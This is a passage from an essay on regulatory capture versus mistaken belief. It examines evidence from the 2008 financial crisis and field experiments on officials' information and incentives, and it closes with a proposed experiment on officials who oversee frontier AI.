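Lobbying reports and job histories give only indirect evidence of what officials believed. The financial crisis of 2008 left much better records, including decades of speeches and testimony, official inquiries, and transcripts of closed meetings at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank. Before the crisis, American lenders had made huge numbers of risky mortgages, and banks had packaged them into securities sold to investors around the world. When house prices fell, the losses spread quickly. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and governments rescued many other firms.

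Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to find the causes of the crisis, and its report supports both explanations of weak oversight. The Commission blamed regulators' failures in large part on a "widely accepted faith in the self-correcting nature of the markets". It also concluded that the financial industry had pushed for deregulation at every opportunity. The industry reported spending $2.7 billion on federal lobbying from 1999 to 2008, and Worth, a finance magazine, cites the Commission's figure of $1 billion in campaign contributions. But many officials had trusted markets long before 1999, so this spending can't have created their faith, though it may have helped preserve it.

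The Commission rejected the explanation that regulators lacked the legal power to act. The Fed could have set standards for mortgage lending, and the SEC could have made the big investment banks hold more capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses), but neither did. The Commission blamed a lack of political will and of courage to challenge the banks, in an ideological climate that discouraged both. This description fits officials who were intimidated about as well as officials who held mistaken beliefs.

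The six Democratic appointees to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission voted for its report, and the four Republican appointees voted against it. According to R Street's *Sizing Up the FCIC Report Five Years Later* (2016), three of the dissenters thought that many causes had interacted, while the fourth, Peter Wallison, mainly blamed government intervention in housing finance. If Wallison was right, lax supervision of banks did less of the damage and so needs less explaining.

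### Alan Greenspan's belief in self-interest

Alan Greenspan chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006. In October 2008 he told a House committee that people, himself especially, who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders were in a state of "shocked disbelief". He said he had found a flaw in the model of the world he had trusted for at least 40 years. He repeated the point in a February 2009 speech, saying that the entire system of managing financial risk had rested on the premise that owners and managers would keep enough capital to stay solvent. Clive Briault, a former British regulator, quotes the speech in his chapter of the International Centre for Financial Regulation's *Making Good Financial Regulation* (2012).

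Alan Greenspan's famous admission of error to Congress in October 2008 is fairly weak evidence that he had been honestly mistaken. By then nobody could claim that the policy had worked, and it is much less shameful to admit an honest mistake than to admit doing favours for banks. Suppose that 90% of honest officials in his position would confess to an error, and that 70% of captured officials would say the same to protect themselves. An observer who had thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of honest error from 50% to only 56%.

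Greenspan's earlier statements are better evidence, because he made them before he had anything to excuse. In 1963 he published *The Assault on Integrity* in a newsletter that the novelist Ayn Rand co-edited. He argued that a businessman's greed protects consumers, because a good reputation is valuable, and that regulation weakens this protection by giving people a false sense of security. He was then a private consultant and would not run the Fed for another 24 years. He was still saying similar things in office, and in a 2002 speech that Briault also quotes, he credited complex financial instruments with making the financial system more flexible and resilient.

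He had sometimes been paid for such opinions. In 1985, as a consultant, he wrote to regulators in support of Lincoln Savings, a lender that wanted an exemption from limits on its investments. Lincoln collapsed in 1989, costing taxpayers more than $2 billion. He had held his general view for over 20 years when he wrote the letter, so the fee is unlikely to have created it, and Lincoln probably hired him because of it.

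Lincoln's collapse also bears on whether the belief was reasonable, because Greenspan had personally vouched for the lender and then seen it destroy itself. Around 2000, Edward Gramlich, a colleague on the Fed's board, suggested sending examiners into the mortgage companies that banks owned. Greenspan opposed the idea, later explaining that he had doubted examiners would find much and had worried that borrowers would take an inspection as a seal of approval. Later warning signs on the Commission's list included reports of predatory lending and a steep rise in household debt.

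Greenspan's case therefore largely meets the standard for mistaken belief. There is strong evidence that he held the belief and good evidence that he had reason to doubt it. The belief also seems to have affected his decisions, since the objection he remembered making to Gramlich's proposal closely resembles the argument of his 1963 essay. This evidence does not cover the other officials who agreed with him, or explain how someone with his views came to run the Fed.

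### Brooksley Born's warning and the replies to it

Several officials took part in a 1998 dispute over derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Banks traded many derivatives privately, outside any exchange, and no regulator could see the whole market. Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, was worried about derivatives. In May 1998 her agency published a paper in which it asked whether this trade needed more regulation, but proposed no rules.

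On the day the paper came out, Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt issued a joint statement expressing "grave concerns" about it, arguing that it could create doubt about the legal status of existing contracts. This was a real problem, because American law made some futures contracts unenforceable if people traded them off an exchange, and a bank that lost money on a deal might have used that law to avoid paying. But Congress could have confirmed the existing contracts and still regulated new ones, so the legal argument doesn't explain why the three also resisted any future regulation.

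Officials gave a broader reason that summer. Lawrence Summers, Rubin's deputy, told Congress that the parties to these contracts were mostly sophisticated institutions that could protect themselves from fraud and from each other's insolvency. Greenspan testified that private deals between professionals needed no regulation beyond the existing supervision of dealers.

This claim was directly tested within two months, when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates, nearly collapsed in September 1998. Some of the world's most sophisticated banks had traded with it without knowing how much it owed others, and the New York Fed had to arrange a $3.6 billion private rescue. Congress nevertheless barred Born's agency for six months from issuing new derivatives rules, and in December 2000 it passed a law that kept most of the private market unregulated.

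Only 12 of 14,253 Fed documents from 1998 to 2008 mentioned the fund, according to VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research. Capture would have given Fed leaders a reason to play down the near-collapse in speeches and rules, but it less easily explains why hundreds of staff economists didn't study it. Their silence looks more like a shared failure to see why the fund mattered, though staff may also avoid subjects that their chairman dislikes.

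Other evidence suggests pressure from bankers. Michael Greenberger, who worked for Born, later recalled that Summers had called her to say that 13 bankers in his office were predicting a terrible financial crisis if she went ahead. Greenberger was Born's ally and wasn't on the call, and even if his account is accurate, we can't tell whether Summers was giving in to the bankers or believed them.

Rubin told the New York Times in October 2008 that he had favoured tighter regulation of derivatives but that all the forces in the system, including the industry, were against it. If so, the statement he signed did not reflect his full view, and pressure explains his conduct better than error does. But his account was also convenient, because by then few people wanted to have opposed tighter regulation. Rubin had more reason than most to prefer this version because he had spent 26 years at Goldman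 Sachs and joined Citigroup after leaving the Treasury.

A joint statement can therefore hide its signers' different motives. Greenspan seems to have believed what he signed, while Rubin, by his own account, had doubts. Treating all three signatures as sincere opinions would overstate the evidence for mistaken belief.

The events of 2008 seem to support Born's position, but they don't prove it. In 1998 most private derivatives concerned interest rates and currencies, and the credit default swap, a kind of insurance against a borrower's default, was still new. The insurer AIG later sold huge amounts of this protection without setting capital aside, and the American government committed more than $180 billion to its rescue. Rules on disclosure and capital could well have exposed the problem earlier, but Born never got as far as proposing any, so nobody can say how well they would have worked.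 She later sat on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, so its criticism of the derivatives law isn't fully independent support for her position.

### The Federal Reserve's closed meetings

Officials speak more freely when voters and bankers aren't listening. The Federal Open Market Committee, made up of the Fed's governors and the presidents of its regional banks, meets in private to set interest rates, and the Fed publishes full transcripts about five years later. In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) used these transcripts to study why the committee was so slow to recognise the financial collapse.

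In an earlier version, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, the three sociologists applied topic modelling to transcripts of the meetings from 2000 to 2008. This statistical method groups words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a subject, so researchers can measure how much of each meeting went to inflation or housing, for example. The sociologists also read the transcripts closely to check the results.

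Macroeconomics, the study of growth, inflation and employment in the whole economy, dominated the discussions throughout. Members talked about house prices, risky mortgages and the securities that banks made from those mortgages, but never connected these subjects to explain how falling house prices could bring down the banks. Even after Lehman failed, they showed surprisingly little awareness that a serious economic collapse had begun. The day after the bankruptcy, they left their main interest rate unchanged at 2%.

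This is much stronger evidence of error than Greenspan's testimony, because the members were speaking at the time, before they knew what they would have to justify. Their mistake also hurt the banks. A committee that understood the danger and wanted to please the industry would have cut rates and organised help sooner, so ignorance explains the delay better than favouritism does.

The transcripts are still not completely candid, because members have known since 1993 that the public will eventually read them. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals once they knew this. A member who privately feared a collapse might have kept quiet. But to explain the pattern, most of the committee would have to have hidden such fears throughout 2008, which seems unlikely.

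Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts* identifies five people who broadly understood what was happening, among them William Dudley of the New York Fed, Janet Yellen of the San Francisco Fed and Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed. Their colleagues on the committee had heard the same presentations, which supports the claim that the committee was wrong on the evidence then available. Yellen was a distinguished macroeconomist, which weakens any suggestion that economic training alone made the mistake unavoidable.

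A more serious limitation of these records is that they come from a committee that sets interest rates and doesn't write mortgage rules or inspect banks. Most of the decisions that critics complain about also came years before 2008. The Fed's governors both set rates and regulate banks and mortgages, so what they said about the economy is relevant to how they regulated. But their failure to recognize a collapse in progress doesn't show why they had declined to restrict risky mortgages in 2003. Researchers would need equally candid records of the discussions about supervision to establish that.

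### The British case: capture, politics or a common mistake

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) failed in similar ways, and its former officials have argued about why. Briault, who ran the authority's retail division from 2004 to 2008, considers regulatory capture, political dominance and "collective intellectual failure" as explanations. He counts regulators as captured if outside influence changes how they act. That influence may come from politicians, consumers or the media as well as the industry, so his definition is much wider than Carpenter and Moss's.

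On this definition, he thinks politicians came closer to capturing the authority than banks did. In May 2005 Prime Minister Tony Blair complained that people saw the FSA as "hugely inhibiting of efficient business". The next month the head of a government task force told the authority's staff about a report called *Regulation: Less is More*. The law required the FSA to consider Britain's competitive position in everything it did. Howard Davies, its first chairman, recalled that members of Parliament attacked him for regulating too intrusively every time he appeared before them. He thinks British banks mostly didn't need to lobby, because politicians made the case for them without any obvious inducement.

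Briault doubts that the authority would have behaved differently without this pressure. Regulators, central banks, politicians and banks all failed to see how much risk was building up. He gives the example of Basel II, a 2004 international agreement that let large banks calculate how much capital they needed with their own models. Briault says regulators accepted this, which a critic might call a gift to the banks, because they generally thought that the major banks had become good enough at managing risk and that the industry had useful technical knowledge. They also expected that letting banks use their own models, if they met certain conditions, would encourage those with weaker risk management to improve. He also notes that the FSA continued its campaign for the fair treatment of customers despite industry opposition, which a thoroughly captured regulator would have been unlikely to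 do.

That last point shows only that the industry didn't control everything. A bank might accept losing on rules about how it treats customers if it was winning on rules about how much capital it must hold.

Briault's argument also has a gap. He asks what the regulators would have done if the political pressure had been removed. If years of pressure had already persuaded them that less regulation was better, they would have kept believing it for some time after the pressure stopped. His question can therefore show that they weren't acting against their beliefs, without ruling out that political pressure had shaped those beliefs.

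He has a reason to spread the blame, because his division supervised Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that suffered a run in September 2007. In another chapter of the same book, the political scientist Andrew Walter describes evidence that is harder to explain as a mistake that everyone shared. According to the FSA's own 2011 report, its staff raised concerns about risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland several times before the bank failed in 2008, but took no firm action. On one occasion the bank's chief executive apparently persuaded them to soften a letter to his board. So the supervisors had seen at least part of the problem. They may have honestly accepted his explanation, but that would still mean the bank had influenced their judgment.

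### What bankers did with their own money

If bankers themselves believed that housing was safe, it is more plausible that regulators did too. Cheng, Raina and Xiong, in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), tested whether bankers believed this by using public records to trace the personal home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers in securitisation. For comparison, they did the same for stock analysts and for lawyers, who were also well paid but had no special knowledge of mortgages.

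The method separates what people believed from what their employers rewarded. A manager who expected a crash might have kept selling mortgage securities because each deal raised his bonus, but he had no such reason to keep expensive property. He should have sold, moved somewhere smaller or at least avoided buying a second home.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong found that the managers did none of these things more than the comparison groups did. They didn't sell before the fall, and some of them bought especially aggressively between 2004 and 2006. On average, they seem not to have expected a crash.

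The test has limits. Selling a family home is expensive and disruptive, so failing to sell is weak evidence. Buying a second home near the peak is much better evidence, though less so if the buyer borrowed most of the price and risked little of his own money. The managers' decisions about their homes are also evidence of what they thought about house prices, not about the mortgages they were packaging. A manager could have known that borrowers were lying about their incomes and still expected rising prices to cover the losses.

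In *Engineering the Financial Crisis* (2011), Friedman and Kraus found that most of the mortgage securities banks bought had the top rating, AAA, or the backing of government-sponsored companies. A common explanation of the crisis is that bankers gambled because they would collect bonuses if they won and taxpayers would pay if they lost. Such bankers should have bought the riskiest securities, which paid the most interest. Friedman and Kraus concluded that the bankers thought they were being careful.

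Capital rules complicate the argument. American banks generally had to hold capital equal to 8% of their assets, after adjusting each asset for its risk. Ordinary home mortgages counted at half their value, so $100 of them required $4 of capital. From 2002, mortgage securities with the top rating, AAA, counted at a fifth of their value, so $100 of them required $1.60. Banks could therefore have bought these securities to reduce the capital they needed rather than because they thought them safe. But securities with the slightly lower AA rating got the same treatment and paid more interest, so a bank that cared only about profit and capital should have preferred them. The choice of AAA securities suggests that banks cared about safety, but it doesn't prove it, because lenders also readily accepted those securities as collateral.

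The banks' losses are cruder evidence of the same kind. An essay published by the Hoover Institution, a think tank, argues that Lehman and Bear Stearns, another investment bank, would have survived if they had only been passing risks on to other people. Their losses suggest self-deception. But managers can do well even when their firm fails. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Lehman together took out about $1 billion through bonuses and share sales, and those at Bear Stearns about $1.4 billion. Some of them lost fortunes in the crash on shares they hadn't sold, but they kept what they had already received.

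All this evidence is about bankers, and it applies only partly to regulators. Regulators usually know less about a product than the people who make it, so if the makers misjudged it, regulators could easily have misjudged it too. But officials may also know about a danger that the industry doesn't. Regulators see many firms at once and have a duty to look for dangers that no single firm has reason to worry about, so a mistake that is forgivable in a mortgage trader may be negligent in a bank supervisor.

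The evidence may be more useful for judging the industry's intent. If lenders thought their mortgages were safe, they may have misled regulators, but they didn't capture them by deceit. However, the managers in the housing study didn't run their companies' lobbying. The earlier finding that lenders who lobbied sold off a growing share of their loans is another reason not to assume that everyone in the business was optimistic.

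Researchers could apply the house-sale test to officials by comparing the property dealings of bank supervisors in 2004–06 with those of civil servants on the same salary in another department, such as Agriculture. If the supervisors were selling while their agencies called the banks sound, that would be strong evidence against honest error. Purchases of second homes in Florida would make it hard to argue that they knew the banks were unsound.

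### Sincere officials and captured policy

James Kwak accepts that many regulators were sincere but still thinks the industry captured them, largely because they identified with and respected bankers. *13 Bankers* (2010), which he wrote with the economist Simon Johnson, describes how Washington came to assume that what was good for Wall Street was good for the country.

Robert Jenkins, who then sat on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, supports this view in his foreword to the International Centre for Financial Regulation's book, where he disagrees sharply with Briault. He remembers watching bankers enter Downing Street during the 2008 panic to advise the government on a problem they had largely created, with almost nobody else in the room. He writes that some supervisors had come to think of the banks as "clients". If officials had trusted bankers only because of their record,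 that trust should have collapsed along with the banks. It survived at least for a while, which suggests that status mattered, though ministers in an emergency also needed to know what was on the banks' books and had few other people to ask.

If officials judged arguments by who made them, as Kwak's account suggests, they should have dismissed outsiders and listened to insiders. Born's defeat fits this account, since she was a lawyer among economists and bankers, but the response to Raghuram Rajan does not. In August 2005 Rajan, a University of Chicago professor and chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole that modern finance might have made a disaster more likely. Summers, who was in the audience, called the paper's basic premise "slightly Luddite". The audience seems to have rejected Rajan's message because it contradicted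 the prevailing theory, despite his strong credentials.

Economists who had no need to please banks made the same mistake. Levy, Mayer and Raviv (2022), in *Economists in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, used software to classify 14,270 working papers from 1999 to 2016 by subject. They found that scholars as a group had paid too little attention to financial crises before 2008 and quickly turned to them afterwards. If regulators and academics were wrong in the same way, the cause was probably something they shared, such as their training or the long period of calm before 2007. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, shared beliefs like these count as capture only if the industry deliberately helped to create them.

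Some academics consulted for banks, so their errors aren't fully independent of the industry. Payment alone doesn't show that the banks changed their views, because a bank would tend to hire an economist who already agreed with it, as Lincoln Savings probably did with Greenspan. Evidence that banks planned to change economists' views would be much stronger, especially if the banks dropped researchers whose results they disliked. It would also help to know whether economists who never took the industry's money saw the danger sooner.

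An industry can also get its way by helping people who already agree with it into office. This kind of capture is particularly hard to detect from records of belief. The official is sincere, his diaries match his speeches, and nobody has paid him. All of this is equally likely whether or not the industry secured his appointment, so it can't help us distinguish the two cases.

The beliefs of all of an agency's members are better evidence of how they were selected than the beliefs of one member. Suppose that 30% of qualified candidates believe that financial markets correct themselves. If nobody considered this belief when choosing members, all five members of an agency would share it only about once in 400 times (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%). Five believers would therefore be strong evidence of selection, but not of who did the selecting, since universities can do it as well as presidents or banks. In an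 article republished by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, Fligstein argues that academic economists had increasingly come to dominate the Fed.

Greenspan's appointment as Federal Reserve chairman shows how hard it is to tell capture from belief. He had been a director of the bank J.P. Morgan. His predecessor, Paul Volcker, had opposed relaxing the barrier between ordinary banking and the securities business, and in 1987 his own board outvoted him on it. President Reagan replaced him with Greenspan that summer. Banks had good reason to be pleased, but Reagan had campaigned on deregulation and won two elections, and he had his own reasons to favor Greenspan's views. Presidents of both parties later reappointed Greenspan. Showing capture would require evidence that the industry worked to get him the job, such as letters to the White House or records of bankers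 blocking rival candidates.

The change of personnel had its clearest effect at Born's own agency. She left in June 1999, and in November her successor, William Rainer, joined the Treasury, the Fed and the SEC in recommending that Congress exempt most private derivatives from the law his agency enforced. The agency had the same legal powers as the year before, and its staff knew more about the danger because they had just watched Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapse. The main change was the person in charge. Records of who recommended Rainer, who else the White House considered and what the banks said about each candidate would be better evidence of capture than anything he later said about derivatives.

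## Experiments that change officials' information or incentives

The records from before 2008 show what some officials believed, but not what they would have decided if they had believed something else. An experiment can show this. Researchers give new information to a randomly chosen group of officials and compare their later decisions with those of the rest. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be alike on average in their donors, ambitions and party loyalties. If their decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the information caused the difference. The same method works for incentives, if researchers can change what an official stands to gain without changing what he knows.

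As in the earlier worked example, better information should sway an official who is mistaken, while a captured official should respond to different incentives. Most experiments that economists and political scientists have run on real officials test only one of these treatments at a time, and they deal with matters much less dangerous than a reactor.

### Mayors who learned that a policy works

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether Brazilian mayors would adopt a policy after hearing evidence for it. At a 2016 convention, they randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter described the letters and the trials that had found that they led more people to pay. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had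 received invitations phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

In municipalities whose mayors weren't invited, 31.7% of respondents said yes. Attending the session raised the figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Mayors who chose to attend were probably keener than those who stayed away, so the economists compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't. The gap was only about 4 points, which they scaled up to allow for the invited mayors who didn't come. The 10.3-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points.

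The session seems to have changed beliefs too. Uninvited officials misjudged the letters' effect by about 7 points on average, measured against the 12% increase quoted in the session. Attending cut that error by a fifth, and both the mayors and the tax officials back home became more accurate. But Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that some mayors simply learned that reminder letters existed, or would have followed a recommendation without evidence. If so, the session worked by giving mayors a new option, as Rodrik would expect, and their beliefs about its effectiveness mattered less.

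Mayors in their last permitted term were about as likely to attend as the others, and not substantially less likely to adopt the letters. This is weak evidence that the mayors weren't acting only to win votes, because the sample was too small to detect modest differences. The letters also bring in money, which most mayors want, so mayors never had to choose between the evidence and their own interests.

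### How officials weigh new evidence

Giving officials accurate information only partly corrects their beliefs. In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, Hjort and colleagues asked how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, then showed them the result of a real study. On average, the officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's result. About a quarter didn't change their estimates at all.

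A rational official should move further when the study is more precise. If his uncertainty and the study's error both follow the normal bell curve, Bayes' rule gives

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate), where k = V/(V + S)

Here V is the variance of the official's belief and S is the variance of the study's result. Suppose he thinks a training course for reactor operators would cut accidents by 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a study then finds a cut of 40%. If the study's standard error is 10 points, k is 100/200 and he should revise his estimate to 30%. If the standard error is 30 points, k is 100/1,000 and he should revise it only to 22%. An official who ignored precision might give both studies a weight of 0.3 and end up at 26% each time, learning too little from the more precise study and too much from the less precise one.

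The Brazilian officials made this kind of mistake, though they gave large studies more weight than small ones. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found something similar among 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and workshops that the two banks ran. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw hypothetical results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, shown with wide, narrow or no margins of error.

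Participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to the margins of error. Together these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a perfectly rational person with the same starting beliefs would. Their 95% range for the true effect would also be 31% too narrow. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. The study found no difference in bias between the two groups, but this is not strong evidence that there was none, because only about a fifth of the participants were policymakers.

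Hjort and colleagues found no bias toward good news. Vivalt and Coville's later experiment is a better test of this because people received good or bad news at random, but its data were hypothetical. If the bias is real, it could lead officials to regulate a product too lightly after good news about the product, or to overvalue a safety rule after good news about the rule. Either mistake can happen without lobbying, but a company that knows about the bias can exploit it by sending officials a steady supply of encouraging results. Vivalt and Coville also found that people responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of margins of error, so an agency could improve its briefings simply by reporting sample sizes.

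### State legislators and AI

The experiment closest to AI oversight measured attention. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 U.S. state legislative offices. Some emails described only the think tank. Others gave expert information about AI or told a story, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives examples of the stories, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error.

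Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar for legislators in December 2021. These are relative increases, so if, for example, 3% of offices had engaged with the plain email, a 34% increase would bring the figure to about 4%.

The experiment can't show that anyone's view of AI changed, let alone their vote. A story that gets attention may even hurt the sender's cause. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) report in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. But the experiment's results still matter for the mistaken-belief explanation, because if a vivid story gets a busy legislator's attention as well as expert information does, the legislator can easily form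 a view of AI from one unrepresentative case. A company with a story about losing to China and a campaigner with a story about a false arrest benefit from this roughly equally.

Offices in states that hadn't yet legislated on AI engaged more, and so did legislatures with more staff and money. So the legislatures that most needed help were often the hardest to reach. This is a capacity problem and provides little evidence about capture.

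Legislators of both parties were equally interested in the emails about ethics in 2021, but that may have changed. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff later used a survey and case studies in *How New Issues Become Polarized* to examine how partisan triggers affected AI policymaking that had at first appeared bipartisan. If legislators now see AI as a partisan issue, they may be quicker to dismiss a briefing they associate with the other party.

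### What the word "donor" buys

Experiments on incentives are harder to run because researchers can't bribe officials. Kalla and Broockman tested one part of the problem legally in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill to ban a chemical. These CREDO members had all given money to political campaigns. The group described them as "active political donors" to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "concerned constituents" to the other 127. The requests were otherwise the same.

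The label made no clear difference to whether an office granted a meeting. About 52% of the offices that knew about the donations did, compared with 57% of the others. But the label did affect who came. The member of Congress or the chief of staff met the visitors in 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations and 2.4% of the others. Those percentages represent only about 8 and 3 offices, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

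This experiment provides much better evidence than observational lobbying studies, because donors normally give to politicians who already agree with them and would have met them anyway. The emails never claimed that the visitors had given money to the politician being contacted. Many offices must have seen the visitors as possible future donors, or thought they had donated before.

It is less clear whether the experiment changed only incentives. An office might think that donors know or care more about policy than other constituents do, and Kalla and Broockman accept that a donation can signal expertise or a shared ideology. The staff could then have been sincerely trying to find the most useful visitors. Telling another group of offices that the visitors were chemists would help to test this. If chemists got the same treatment as donors, perceived expertise could explain much of the result.

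The experiment didn't establish how access affects policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and Congress never voted on it. The visitors also wanted a stricter rule, so donor influence doesn't always favour lax oversight, though regulated companies tend to have more money than advocates of stricter rules.

### Judges who took a course in economics

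Interested parties can also pay to teach officials a whole way of thinking. In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne launched an economics course for American federal judges. According to a blog post, Tech Deeps' *Manne seminars* (2019), corporations and conservative funders such as the Olin Foundation supported it. Ash, Chen and Naidu studied how the course affected judges' rulings in *Ideas Have Consequences* (2026). Almost half of federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999.

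Nobody assigned judges to the course at random, so this is a natural experiment, in which researchers look for circumstances that imitate random assignment. Comparing judges who attended with judges who didn't would be misleading if conservatives were more likely to attend. The economists instead compared each judge's rulings before and after the course, and used other judges' rulings over the same period to allow for changes that affected everyone. In an invented example, a judge rules against government agencies in 40% of cases before the course and 50% afterwards, while colleagues who didn't attend go from 40% to 43%. The estimated effect of the course is 7 points, because the judge would probably have moved 3 points anyway.

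This works only if judges didn't choose to attend when their views were already changing. The course was popular with judges of all backgrounds. It often had more applicants than places and admitted them first come, first served, so when a judge got in depended partly on luck. A judge who had recently become interested in free markets might still have applied faster than others. But The Intercept (2018) quotes an earlier draft, based on 380,000 appeal court cases, that describes a "sharp and sudden increase" in votes against labour and environmental agencies after attendance. A sudden increase fits an effect of the course better than a slow change of mind.

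Ash and colleagues also found that judges who had attended used more economic language, reached more conservative decisions in economic cases, favoured laxer enforcement of competition law and gave longer criminal sentences. In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues estimated that sentences were 20%, or about 10 months, longer once the Supreme Court had given judges more discretion over sentencing. They also found in the draft that judges began to use more economic language after working with colleagues who had attended. If ideas spread in this way, some of the judges used for comparison were partly exposed to the same ideas, and the study may have underestimated the effect of attending.

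Federal judges serve for life, and attending the course didn't change their pay or the law they had to apply, so the study is good evidence that teaching can make officials more sceptical of regulation without changing their material incentives. Some of the effect may have come from spending time with the lecturers and the other judges, which would be closer to Kwak's cultural capture.

The study measures how much the course changed judges, but not whether it brought them closer to the truth. The course could have corrected a mistake by teaching them to notice real costs they had ignored, or created one by teaching them to overlook real benefits. The funding doesn't prove capture, since the donors might sincerely have thought that judges needed to know some economics.

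### Officials who know and still don't act

Governments also neglect good evidence when nobody has misled or paid them. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run to improve their communications with residents. The cities later adopted the tested versions in only 27% of cases. The strength of a trial's results did little to predict adoption. Whether the trial had changed a letter or email the city already sent mattered far more, because staff could then keep using the new wording, while a new kind of message needed somebody to take charge of it. This finding points to organisational inertia as a leading cause of low adoption, although it isn't experimental, because nobody randomly assigned cities to old or new messages.

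The Brazilian results fit this. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have used reminder letters at the same rate as the uninvited group, about 42% of their municipalities used them after the session and 58% didn't. There was no reminder-letter industry that could have influenced the 58%. Some may have had too few staff or more important priorities.

This weakens a common argument for capture, that officials knew about a danger and did nothing. If captured officials never act on such a briefing and honest ones fail to act 58% of the time, inaction favours capture by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.58, or about 1.7. An observer who thought capture was 50% likely should then raise that estimate to about 63%. The rate of inaction among honest AI or nuclear officials could be quite different.

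### How well the results fit frontier technology

Reminder letters are close to the easiest policy to promote by informing officials, because they are cheap, they pay for themselves and a mayor can order them without upsetting anyone influential. Hjort and colleagues warn that changing beliefs may not change policy as readily when a measure is expensive, technically demanding or politically sensitive. A rule that kept an AI model off the market until independent testers approved it would be all three.

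The evidence would also be harder to judge. Several trials had measured how much reminder letters raise tax payments, so the researchers could tell which mayors were wrong and by how much. Nobody has run a trial of licensing for frontier AI, and experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers could still test narrower beliefs, such as whether a model stays within the limits its developer set. A government that adopts a rule may not learn for many years whether the decision was right, because a good rule and an unnecessary one would both probably be followed by a long period without accidents.

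Nobody came to argue with the mayors the week after the session, but an AI company would send someone to rebut a critical briefing. An honest official might find the rebuttal persuasive, and it would then look to an outsider as if he had known the truth and given in to pressure.

A similar experiment on AI officials would therefore be more informative if it changed their positions than if it did not. If a private briefing led officials to support much stricter rules, that would be strong evidence that their earlier beliefs had kept them from doing so, since their donors and job prospects would not have changed. If the briefing had no effect, the cause could be capture, inertia, a persuasive rebuttal or a poor briefing.

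### A possible experiment on AI officials

A better experiment would change information and incentives separately among the same officials. Suppose that several agencies and state legislatures asked staff who work on AI to review real proposals for safety requirements, each aimed at a named company. Every official would recommend for or against the requirement and estimate the chance that the company's model would fail seriously within a year. Chance would then decide:

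- whether he first got a confidential briefing on independent tests that had found a fault in the model;
- whether an outside critic or a respected industry engineer gave the briefing, using identical figures;
- whether the company would later learn his name and recommendation.

An official who hopes for a job or fears an attack by a super PAC has much less reason to be lenient if the company will never know what he recommended. An inspector would see every recommendation with the official's name on it, so all officials would expect someone to check their work. Regulatory capture and mistaken beliefs would then predict different patterns.

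| Official | After the briefing | If the critic gives it instead of the engineer | If the company will see his name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but mistaken | Higher estimate of the risk, stricter | Little difference | No change |
| Informed but captured | Little change | Little difference | Softer |
| Shares the industry's outlook | Stricter, if he trusts the source | Smaller effect | Little change |
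| Held back by inertia | Higher estimate, same recommendation | Little difference | No change |

Without officials' estimates of risk, researchers couldn't distinguish an official who rejected the briefing from one who believed it and still recommended nothing. Asking for the estimates before and after the briefing would also show who already knew about the danger.

The experiment would need a fairly large sample. If 30% of officials recommended the requirement without the briefing and 40% did with it, researchers would need about 360 officials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 38% of the invited officials attended, as in Brazil, the difference between the groups would shrink from 10 percentage points to 3.8, and the experiment would need about seven times as many people. The briefing would therefore have to be part of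 the officials' job. State legislatures have enough offices for an experiment on this scale.

Officials would also have to agree to take part, and a captured official could refuse or behave unusually well while researchers were watching. Using real proposals instead of invented ones would discourage officials from faking good behaviour, though agencies might reasonably hesitate to let chance affect real decisions. They could limit the risk by having a second official, outside the experiment, make the final decision.

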